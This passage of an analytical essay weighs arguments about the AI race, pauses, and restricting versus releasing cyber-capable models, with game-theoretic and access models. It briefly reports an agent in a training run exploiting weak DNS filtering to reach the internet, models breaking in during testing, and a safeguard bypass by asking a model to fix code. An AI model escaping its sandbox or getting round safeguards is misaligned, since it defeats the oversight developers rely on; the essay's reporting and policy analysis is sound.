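*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* challenges the claim that China would use the power worse. It objects that Amodei's case rests on China being autocratic, which describes how a government treats its own people. The safety of other countries, it argues, depends on whether a government is aggressive. Anthropic's paper partly answers this by also accusing China of hacking foreign governments and companies. It notes that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could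 have used it against American infrastructure. But an American government could also use such a model against other countries, and Anthropic would have to show that an American government is less likely to do so.

Bauschard's more basic objection is that if AI becomes powerful enough to matter more than industry, alliances and armies, there is no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. An American victory in the race would then be worth little, even to Americans.

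### A race between two countries

Carlsmith tests the argument's conclusion with a simple game in which our country and a rival can each rush to build superintelligence or hold back. The chance of extinction is 50% if we build it and the rival does not, 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes, because both then have more time for safety research. If humanity survives a race, the winner shapes the world that follows. If neither country rushes, the result is somewhere between the world we would choose and the one the rival would choose.

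Let extinction be worth 0 to us, a world shaped by us 1, and the shared outcome s. If the rival waits, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.9 × s. Waiting is therefore better when

s > 0.5 / 0.9 = 5/9.

We should wait, in other words, if sharing the future is worth more than about 56% of winning outright.

Suppose a world shaped by the rival is worth 0.5 to us and the shared outcome is worth 0.75. Suppose also that if both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters. If the rival rushes, then rushing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.35 to us, and waiting is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

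| Value to us | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| We wait | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| We rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

We do best by waiting if the rival waits and rushing if it rushes. If the rival sees the game the same way but thinks it is the safer side, there are two stable outcomes, one where both wait and one where both rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each will go after a hare if he expects the other to leave.

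People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both then rush, although both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith's game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the shared outcome is worth less. If that outcome is worth 0.5, for example, mutual waiting is worth 0.45, which is better than a mutual race but worse than rushing alone.

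In a prisoner's dilemma, each side will cheat unless something changes its incentives, whereas in a stag hunt each side mainly needs enough confidence that the other is waiting. With the values in the table, waiting is the better bet if the chance that the rival waits is above 46%. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling here, because a country that is sure its rival will rush has a reason to rush too, which gives the rival the same reason.

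The game changes if the rival thinks extinction is impossible but otherwise has the same values. It expects 1 from rushing alone and 0.75 from waiting together, so it rushes if we wait. If we rush, it expects 0.75 from joining the race and 0.5 from staying out, so it rushes then too. It sees no gain in an agreement to wait, since it values a mutual race as much as mutual waiting. We would then rush as well, and get 0.35 instead of 0.675. Evidence that convinces the doubtful side could therefore do more to prevent a race than greater caution from the worried side.

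The table also assumes that the second system finished does no harm. Carlsmith notes that a second developer may add to the danger, because its alignment efforts can fail even if the first developer's succeed. If the failures were independent, humanity would have a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance of surviving a mutual race. The race would be worth 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 to us, less than the 0.2 we would get by letting the rival rush alone. Waiting would then be best whatever the rival did, and if the rival rushed, our waiting would lower the chance of extinction from 80% to 60%.

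The argument from rivals depends on the first powerful system largely settling the outcome, an assumption its supporters rarely state. If each careless developer instead adds its own risk, having one fewer reduces the total.

### Burning a lead

A country or company that is ahead can slow down without falling behind, as long as it does not use up its whole lead. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that time on making its own systems safe. If the two countries were level, he said, the United States would have to worry both that China's systems were unsafe and that China would dominate it.

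How much six months would help depends on how quickly research reduces the risk. If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, six months would bring it down to 47%. If it halves each year, six months would bring it down to 35%. Reaching the 10% in Carlsmith's game would take about 15 years at the slower rate and 2.3 years at the faster one. Even 2.3 years is longer than the 24 months at the top of Anthropic's range, so using up a lead on safety work can reduce the danger but is unlikely to be a substitute for both sides waiting.

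The lead over China is also a national lead, not any one company's. A company that is 12 months ahead of its Chinese competitors may be only weeks ahead of an American one, in which case it can delay only those weeks before a rival catches up. Amodei therefore proposed in January that a common legal framework govern the race between companies in democracies.

A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, but speeding up uses the time that the lead was supposed to provide. Amodei prefers chip controls for that reason. In a stag hunt, though, each side needs to trust that the other will wait, and China's response to his essay suggests that the controls make such trust harder to establish. The United States may have to choose between a longer lead, which would give it more room to slow down, and a better chance that nobody races.

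Some safety measures use up little of a lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that AI safety affects the race so little that it is unclear whether it helps or hurts. A rough calculation supports this for monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. According to a study that Anthropic cites, stricter chip controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed for everything the American companies did, the effective ratio would still be about nine to one. A long pause, by contrast, would directly use up the time in a lead.

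### When companies held back alone

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its own work without waiting for its competitors to do the same. On August 7 it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

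On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development over safety.

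OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure beyond the monitoring estimate. The pause may also have helped the company keep researchers. Andrew Freedman of the safety organisation Fathom argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more of them would have left OpenAI without it.

Anthropic did not follow. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it applied the safeguards in its risk report, and it later kept to that view. Axios noted that both companies were delaying some releases or giving selected partners access first, but neither was stopping.

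The second pause began after an incident on September 20. An agent in a training run exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI said it would abandon the training run and start a new one with more alignment work, so it lost whatever computing power it had already used on that run. The pause ended on October 1 and did not affect ChatGPT or OpenAI's other public services.

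At about the same time, OpenAI held back a new model that had not met its safety standards. Several scientists welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. But Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical, saying that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

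The Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, frozen the configuration of some training environments and paused non-essential training. The newspaper described these measures as a response to break-ins by Anthropic's own models during testing, so they are not evidence that OpenAI's restraint persuaded a competitor.

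Anthropic has also delayed training voluntarily. A spokesperson told Mills that the company had postponed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security, and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic did not say how long the delay lasted or what it cost. There is no public sign that a rival responded, and a rival could hardly have matched the delay without knowing its length.

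OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop important work for a week or two and stay near the frontier. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available. But two weeks is a small part of even a short lead, so the pauses don't show what competitors would do if a company stopped for a year. They are also weak evidence that others will follow a good example. The September calls for a slowdown came soon after OpenAI's first pause, but Amodei attributed his change of mind to the Hugging Face attack and to AI's growing role in building new AI.

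### Training, release and open weights

The objection is strongest against delays in training a model or using it internally for research. A company that goes without either for long will probably lose its place at the frontier.

A company can keep its technical lead without releasing its models. Mills reports that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI have debated reserving future frontier models for internal use. Competition gives companies only indirect reasons to release a model. Sales help pay for the next one, and Anthropic's paper argues that China could gain an advantage by spreading cheap AI around the world even if its models were somewhat weaker. These reasons may be good, but they are about money and influence, which a company could also gain by selling a less dangerous model.

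The same argument supports withholding model weights. A developer that publishes its best model gives every competitor a copy, including those it considers careless. Anyone who opposes a pause because China would catch up has a strong reason to oppose open weights for frontier models too.

### An argument that every side can use

A common reply is that this reasoning would justify everyone in racing. A Chinese laboratory could say that the Americans will not stop, that their agents have already attacked another company, and that their leading developers openly want to keep China behind. OpenAI and Anthropic could say much the same about each other. If they all act on the argument, they get the race that each says it wants to avoid.

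A country that admits to being less careful than its rival could still accept the argument if it dislikes the rival enough. Swapping the two risks in Carlsmith's game gives a 60% chance of extinction if we finish first and a 50% chance if the rival does. If a surviving world shaped by us is worth 1, winning is worth 0.4 and losing is worth half the value of a world shaped by the rival. We would still prefer to win unless we thought the rival's world was worth at least 80% of ours.

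Defenders can answer that a good argument does not become bad because others misuse it. If one side really is more careful, its claim is true even when a less careful rival says the same thing. If the more careful side withdraws out of fairness, only the less careful ones remain in the race. This is correct, so nobody can dismiss the argument merely because a rival makes it too.

But each side is judging its own case, and its staff and investors profit if it decides to continue. A company that justifies continuing by saying it is more careful should therefore let outsiders check that claim. This is one reason Amodei's promise to admit evaluators matters, even though it doesn't slow development. The company should also be willing to give up some of its lead to work on safety, since a developer that always moves as fast as it can is no better for the world than a careless one with the same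 lead.

Carlsmith also describes the option of dropping out of the race, even if that means falling behind. A developer might do this because it refuses to be the one that risks destroying humanity, wants to reduce the pressure on others, or wants to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would adopt. It could still do safety research and share the results. The remaining developers would be as dangerous as before, but the developer that left would no longer add to the risk.

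Whether leaving the race is better than staying depends on how many competitors remain and how close they are. If ten equally careless companies are level, the departure of a more careful one hardly changes who finishes first. If a company has only one competitor, and that competitor is much more reckless, leaving could be a serious mistake. Neither case is a reason to refuse a pause that the others would join. Amodei accepts this in principle, since his conditions for a pause are that China takes part and that others can verify it.

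## The objection that restriction hurts defenders more than attackers

An attacker can get around a delay more easily than a rival who builds its own system, because the attacker only needs access to one that already exists. Critics argue that withholding therefore mostly delays people who have no other way to get access, and that many of them are defenders. For example, an intelligence agency might steal the weights of a model that finds software flaws, or buy access through a front company, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used program has to wait.

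By the summer of 2026, some commentators thought events had settled the matter. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that no one could still restrict AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users, because free open-weight models had caught up with frontier models.

That claim, that restriction fails, is weaker than the claim that it backfires. If attackers and defenders both found a substitute next week, withholding the flaw finder would bring no benefit and little harm. Restriction hurts defenders more only if attackers find substitutes sooner than defenders do, and if defenders could have turned the withheld model into real protection.

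### Who finds a substitute first

Commey makes the objection precise by modeling what happens while a laboratory keeps a dual-use system under controlled access. Each outsider looks for an adequate substitute and finds one at a constant rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The rates for independent routes add up, so someone who would get a stolen copy at a rate of 0.3 per year and a comparable foreign model at 0.4 would have a total rate of 0.7.

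The chance of having found a substitute within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). To compare whole futures rather than single dates, Commey also discounts later access. At a discount rate of ρ, permanent access that begins at time T is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. The average of e^(−ρT) over all possible waits is λ/(λ + ρ), so the expected discounted time with access is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

Discounted access under restriction rises with λ, the rate at which a group finds substitutes. Restriction therefore gives sophisticated attackers more discounted access than defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. In Commey's illustrative baseline, ρ is 0.35.

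| | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of finding a substitute, per year | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance of access within a year | 61% | 50% |
| Discounted years of access under restriction | 2.09 | 1.90 |
| Discounted years of access after immediate release | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Discounted years lost to restriction | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Restriction delays both attackers and defenders but hurts defenders somewhat more. A given defender would still find a substitute for the withheld AI before a given attacker about 42% of the time.

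Attackers could be faster than defenders. In Commey's model, each group decides how much effort to put into searching for a substitute, and it finds one sooner if it values the capability more or can get around the restriction more easily. An intelligence agency can assign a team to the search and is willing to break the law, while a hospital has to obtain its tools legally and may have nobody assigned to look.

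### When release helps attackers more

Restriction is only half of the comparison, because release gives attackers the model too. If a group finds the model q units useful, immediate release adds

q × e^(−λt)

to the capability it could expect to have after t years. This is the model's usefulness multiplied by the chance that the group would otherwise still be without one. With the baseline rates and equal usefulness, release adds 0.50 units to defenders after one year and 0.39 to sophisticated attackers. Commey then gives examples in which the result reverses.

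Defenders may already find substitutes faster than attackers do. Suppose defenders find them at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at 0.2. Release then adds 0.82 units to attackers and 0.22 to defenders, since most defenders would have found a substitute within the year anyway. This could happen if the defenders were large software companies with their own models and the attackers were a gang that nobody would sell to.

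The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defense. If attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (2 a year against 0.5) but get five times as much use out of the model, release adds 0.68 units to attackers and 0.61 to defenders. Even the baseline assumes that the model is slightly more useful to attackers, at 1.10 units against 0.95. With the baseline values, release adds more to attackers throughout the first seven months, but more to defenders after a year. People could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same numbers, depending on whether they are worried about the next few months or the next few years.

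In practice, the most important exception to this objection is opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a flaw-finding model only if it were easy to get. They would almost never find a substitute, so release gives them almost the full benefit of the model, more than it gives anyone else. Publishing the model may make little difference to a state agency, but it would immediately help a small extortion gang that could not find flaws by itself.

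One answer is to publish the weights with safeguards built in. Sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards, but casual users may not bother. In the baseline case, Commey assumes that the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders' work 13% less effective. The 62% figure may be too optimistic, because one skilled person can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model, which casual users can then misuse without any skill.

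### Where release overtakes control

These effects can be combined to ask how fast attackers would have to be before broad release became the better policy. Let B be the advantage of release over control if sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute. B is negative if release would then do more harm than good. Let H be the yearly harm those attackers do once they have the capability. In the simplest version of Commey's model, the advantage of release is

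B + (H/ρ) × λ / (λ + ρ),

where λ is the attackers' rate. The second part grows as attackers get faster, because control then prevents less and less of the harm they do. If B is negative but B + H/ρ is positive, there is exactly one rate at which the two policies are equally good:

λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ), where θ = −ρB/H.

Suppose H is 1 and ρ is 0.35, so H/ρ is 2.86. If B is −2, θ is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.82 a year, an average wait of about 15 months. The attackers in Commey's baseline have a rate of 0.95 a year, just above the threshold, so release would be better. If their rate were 0.70, the same as the defenders', control would be better.

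There may be no threshold. If B is −3, release is worse at every rate, because even if attackers found a substitute instantly, that would offset only 2.86 units of release's disadvantage. B could be that low because opportunists would do a great deal of damage, or because published weights might cause an irreversible loss. If wide access brings benefits large enough to make B positive, release is better however slowly attackers find a substitute.

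People who favour release often point out that a hostile government already has a comparable model. Restriction then takes nothing from that government, but this alone does not justify release. Suppose release would reduce harm by 0.5 units a year through better defence and increase it by 0.3 through opportunistic misuse, a net gain of 0.2 a year. Release would also carry a one-time expected loss because the weights could not be recalled. At a discount rate of 35% a year, a loss of 0.4 units would be equivalent to 0.14 a year, so release would be worthwhile. A loss of 1 unit would be equivalent to 0.35 a year, so restriction would be better even though it took nothing from the government.

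### Four policies under 2,048 sets of assumptions

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with few restrictions. In this comparison, a large gap between what attackers and defenders can do is disproportionately harmful.

Attackers are faster than defenders in the baseline, as the objection claims, but a defender-first window still scores best, at −1.07, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights at −1.11. Controlled access scores −1.46 and minimally restricted weights −1.96. Some delay can therefore be worthwhile even if the objection's central premise is true.

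To see how much depends on the assumptions, Commey varied 13 of them together and recorded the best policy in each of 2,048 combinations. Commey then repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges.

| Best policy | Share of settings, main ranges | Share of settings, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
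| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are the shares of settings in which each policy won. Commey spread the settings evenly over ranges chosen for illustration, so 43.6% does not mean that safeguarded release has a 43.6% chance of being right. The shares change when the ranges do. With the narrow ranges, controlled access won in only 7.7% of settings and minimally restricted weights in 0.5%. About 7% of the results in the main ranges were close to ties.

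Controlled access came out best in 25% of the settings where sophisticated attackers were slowest, relative to defenders, to find a substitute, and in 13% of those where they were fastest, which is the effect the objection describes. But its share rose from 2.5% to 38% between the lowest and highest quarters of the range for opportunistic misuse, and fell from 32% to 6.5% as the general benefits of access grew. Within these ranges, how quickly sophisticated attackers find a substitute matters less than how much damage amateurs would do and how much everyone else would benefit from the model.

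The model's assumptions about benefits are also the most open to challenge. Commey counts privacy, competition, local control and the freedom to inspect an AI model among the benefits, and assumes that they increase with the openness of the release. The tests vary the size of the increase but always assume that more open releases bring greater benefits. If open weights bring few benefits of this kind, controlled access should do better than the table suggests. The model includes catastrophe only as a one-time loss that the analyst has to supply, so the results are of little use for judging a system that might cause one.

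### How far behind open-weight models are

Nobody has measured the rates at which attackers and defenders find substitutes. The nearest evidence is the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones.

AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, compared open-weight and closed models on 70 narrow hacking tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of July 2026. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older. In 2025 the institute had found a lag of six to ten months. It warned that the new figure does not predict how future open models will compare. In longer simulated attacks, the institute found a lag of up to seven months, but Commey notes that it considers this evidence weaker because it ran only a handful of simulations. The Decoder's *open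 weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI concluded defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

A later, less dramatic estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the same result in October in *The Epoch Brief*, for the research group Epoch AI.

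The lag in general ability looks shorter. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about four months on two different measures, though Mozilla campaigns for open technology. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

A model's general score is a poor guide to whether it can adequately replace another model for hacking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, thought Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it scored significantly below the newest frontier models on tests of hacking ability. Cloutier and his co-authors also warn against measuring open models' lag with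 one fixed set of tests, because each test suits the models of a particular period. Once all new models pass a test, it shows no gap between them, however large the gap is on harder tasks.

The comparisons also leave out withheld models, which matter most to this dispute, because researchers outside a company can usually test only what it has released. If a company is withholding a model because it is far better at hacking than anything on sale, open-weight models may take longer to match it than they took to match the company's earlier models.

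A more basic difficulty with using the lag to support the objection is that attackers and defenders can both download a comparable open-weight model the day it is published. Suppose the rates in Commey's baseline cover every other route to access, and open-weight releases add a route for both groups with an average wait of five months, or a rate of 2.4 a year. The rates would rise to 3.35 for attackers and 3.10 for defenders, and their discounted access would be 2.59 and 2.57 years. The attackers' advantage would shrink from 0.18 discounted years to 0.02. A short lag is therefore good evidence that restriction achieves little, but it is also evidence that restriction does not leave defenders far behind.

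That conclusion assumes that both groups can use what they download. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. A government hacking unit can afford that, but a small hospital cannot and has to rent access from a company that runs the model. Defenders may also lack people who know what to do with the results. If open-weight models reach attackers and defenders together but only attackers can use them quickly, attackers regain the advantage. Publishing the withheld model would not remove that advantage, because defenders would have the same trouble running it.

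### Cheaper models

Prices matter as well as availability. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold each year. If hacking followed the same trend, a search for software flaws that costs $1,000 in computing today would cost $77 next year and about $6 the year after.

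Prices already differ widely between models. AISI estimates that a simulated attack in which the model processed 100 million tokens would cost about 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, 46 dollars with GLM-5.2, and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the developers' list prices, but AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so actual costs might differ. The estimates also don't show that the cheapest model achieves as much as the others with 100 million tokens.

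Falling prices strengthen the case that withholding cannot work for long, since more people can afford a substitute every year, but they do not show whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare because attacks were becoming cheaper and more accessible. But a hospital's security team can also search its systems for vulnerabilities more cheaply.

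Defenders probably have more work left than attackers once a flaw is found. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to check each reported flaw, write a repair, make sure it breaks nothing and get everyone to install it. Much of the defender's cost is skilled labour, so if computing becomes almost free and labour does not, attackers save a larger share of their costs. Withholding a new model delays this a little by keeping the cheapest version of the newest abilities off the market. Releasing it to everyone would not help defenders with the labour.

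### What a restriction on one model leaves out

Withholding a model may also matter less than it seems, because the model is only one part of a system that finds flaws. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) put a very small open-weight model inside a set of tools that experts had built by hand. The whole system found all the flaws the researchers had planted in a test program, but the model found few or none without the expert-built parts. The researchers conclude that restricting access to a model is "necessary but not sufficient", and that evaluators should assess the complete system.

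The result supports both sides. A capable group can make up for a weaker model with better tools, so it can manage with a weaker substitute than a comparison of the models alone suggests. But the tools required expertise that opportunists lack. They would gain a lot from a frontier model that works without such help, so withholding it is still worthwhile. The experiment also used only planted flaws in one program, so it does not show that a small model with good tools could match a frontier model against well-defended software.

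Riegler and his co-authors describe a June 2026 dispute that depended on what counts as a substitute. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by disabling them for all customers. Anthropic understood the order to be a response to a method of bypassing its safeguards, mostly by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without a bypass. The government lifted the order on June 30, after its researchers tested the safeguards and judged them extremely strong.

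The dispute was over what researchers call marginal risk, the harm that access to a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. If Anthropic was right about the other models, the order took a repair tool from every customer and almost nothing from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that claim, and a model that finds the same simple flaws as its competitors may still find difficult ones that they miss. The two sides had no agreed way to measure the difference.

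The attack on Hugging Face is a clearer example of a restriction that obstructed defenders. The response team wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands, which the models' safeguards treated as an attempt at hacking. OpenAI had turned off safeguards of this kind for the attacking agents.

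Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM 5.2 running on its own machines, which kept sensitive records inside the company. An open-weight model helped the defenders here, but the episode also shows that a well-staffed defender can find a substitute quickly. Hugging Face recommended that providers keep their safeguards and that defenders have a vetted model ready to run in-house. A volunteer maintainer might not manage that. Commey points out that nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work.

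### Weaknesses that two companies kept secret

The objection assumes that defenders need the withheld capability to protect themselves. In late 2026, two companies withheld discoveries that defenders could largely do without. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve without a secret key. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so an ordinary software update can't fix them and users have to move to different methods.

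The US standards institute NIST has published suitable post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. They rest on different mathematics that the discoveries do not affect. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

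The case for keeping a method of breaking cryptography secret is strong because an attacker needs the method, while a bank only needs to know which cryptography to replace. Publishing the method would therefore help attackers a great deal and most defenders hardly at all. A tool that finds flaws is different, because defenders have to run it to learn where their flaws are.

Defenders also need a long time to switch to safer encryption. The NSA (2026), the US agency that breaks codes and secures government systems, warned on December 2 that some devices have built-in cryptography that may be difficult or impossible to update. Their owners may have to replace the hardware. The agency added that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later, so a message they intercept this year could still become readable after its sender has switched to safer methods.

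The NSA and two other US offices said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If an attack needs that much computing power, publication would help governments and large companies rather than small criminals, which is the reverse of the usual problem with open weights.

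Secrecy did have a drawback, mainly because it covered the existence of the weaknesses as well as the method. VandeHei reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the matter since the summer. The general warning did not come until December. An organisation that bought thousands of devices in September may have chosen ones it will have to replace. A short warning could have prevented this without describing any attack. The government had a reason to hesitate, since announcing that a weakness exists lets other researchers know it is worth looking for.

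Outsiders also have to trust the companies' account. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete, practical attack is easy to verify, because its discoverers can hand over code that recovers keys. A subtler improvement may need human experts to check exactly what has been proved, and secrecy prevents most of them from doing so. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which apparently conflicting warnings left even security specialists unsure how serious the threat was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

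The companies publish some of this work. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use. Willison (2026) quotes Green as saying there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, while the world is choosing its next generation of cryptography. A sensible rule would be to publish attacks on methods that nobody uses yet and to restrict attacks on methods that people depend on until they are replaced.

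### Whether the secret will keep

How long the companies can keep the secret depends on how soon somebody else makes the same discovery. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the field's foundations, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography.

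The companies' experience supports her. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within a few months, and VandeHei reports that Google had made similar progress to a lesser extent. But the joint statement does not specify whether the two laboratories found the same weaknesses. All three companies also have unusually strong models and a lot of computing power, so a laboratory without either might take much longer.

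As a rough calculation, suppose that, from the start of December, a hostile government would need one year on average to rediscover a weakness, with the same chance in every month. It would then have a 44% chance of succeeding by the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have finished moving their own systems. If it needed three years on average, the chance would be 18%. Many other organisations will move more slowly than these two companies, so they will be exposed for longer. Secrecy can give them more time, but this helps only if they use it to replace their cryptography.

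Goldwasser objects to slowing or stopping the research, and Anthropic and OpenAI cite her on this point. She does not want the companies to publish everything, though. She considers responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, and she welcomes coordination with security agencies.

VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them paused. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA has disputed such accounts.

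The fear of theft is reasonable, because a laboratory that develops an attack creates something a spy could steal, and a pause would leave less to take. But if the laboratories had never looked, bank managers and hospital administrators would have had no warning in December, and a hostile government that found the weakness would have kept quiet and used it. Defenders therefore gain a great deal from the first discovery but much less from work that turns a known weakness into a practical attack, because by then they already know that they have to move. That work is also what a thief would most like to have.

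Laboratories could pause selectively, stopping work on attacks against the old cryptographic methods while continuing to test the new ones. On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on certain kinds of lattice-based cryptography, which underlies some of the leading post-quantum methods. Goldwasser says the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten any system in use today. If the replacements do have a practical weakness, it would be far better to find it before every bank and hospital has installed them.

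## Giving defenders access before the public

Giving defenders access before the public is a compromise for developers that worry about both attackers and delay. It works only if the developer chooses the right defenders and they finish their repairs before the public release.

### Choosing the defenders

Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for shaping who can use an AI system so that defenders gain more than attackers. The restrictions tighten as the system's abilities become more dangerous. A developer can promote a low-risk model to everyone, perhaps by publishing its weights or paying important defenders to adopt it. With a riskier model, the developer checks who its customers are and monitors what they do. It withholds the most dangerous models by default and gives access to only a handful of defenders.

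The developer chooses which defenders get early access by considering how much harm would follow if an attacker broke into an organisation's systems, and whether the organisation can use a dangerous tool safely and well. A large software company usually qualifies on both counts. A water utility may be just as critical but have no security staff. A small security firm may not be critical itself, but it can pass the benefits on to hundreds of clients.

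Developers could combine several schemes:

| Scheme | Who gets access | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Support for security companies | Many start-ups and established vendors | Build products that protect critical infrastructure, with early access and financial incentives |
| Authorisation for researchers | Many vetted security researchers | Use dual-use abilities, such as writing attack code, under monitoring |
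| Rapid response group | A small group of trusted defenders | Repair important software and improve the detection of attacks |
| Attack testing as a service | Very few operators, possibly a government | Run simulated attacks on other organisations and report the weaknesses |

Supporters of differential access worry that it leaves out some defenders. Careful vetting favours organisations that already have good security, so those with the weakest security are likely to wait longest. Many schools and hospitals could not make much use of the model even if admitted. If attackers obtain similar tools in the meantime, these organisations would be worse off than before.

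A developer can reduce the problem by building safer, less capable tools from the model and distributing those widely. Attack testing as a service also helps, because a hospital can learn about its security weaknesses without handling the model, though it still has to find someone to repair them.

### How long a head start has to be

Security researchers have long used a similar delay. They normally report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish the details later. The usual deadline for publishing is 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available if the maker finishes early. The deadline pushes the maker to work quickly, and waiting to publish gives users time to update.

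Commey points out that a defender-first window has the same structure as reporting a software flaw privately before it is made public. The developer delays release while defenders work and hopes attackers do not find another route first. But a report of one flaw goes to the people who can repair it, whereas a new model may find thousands of flaws in programs whose maintainers do not have the model and did not expect the work.

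Suppose that a selected defender puts protection in place at a rate of μ per year and attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate of λ. If the window lasts τ years, the chance that the defender finishes before both the attackers and the public release is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first part is the chance that the defender would beat the attackers if the window never closed. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

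| Length of window | Fast defenders, slow attackers (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95) | Slow defenders, fast attackers (μ = 0.5, λ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 33% | 6% |
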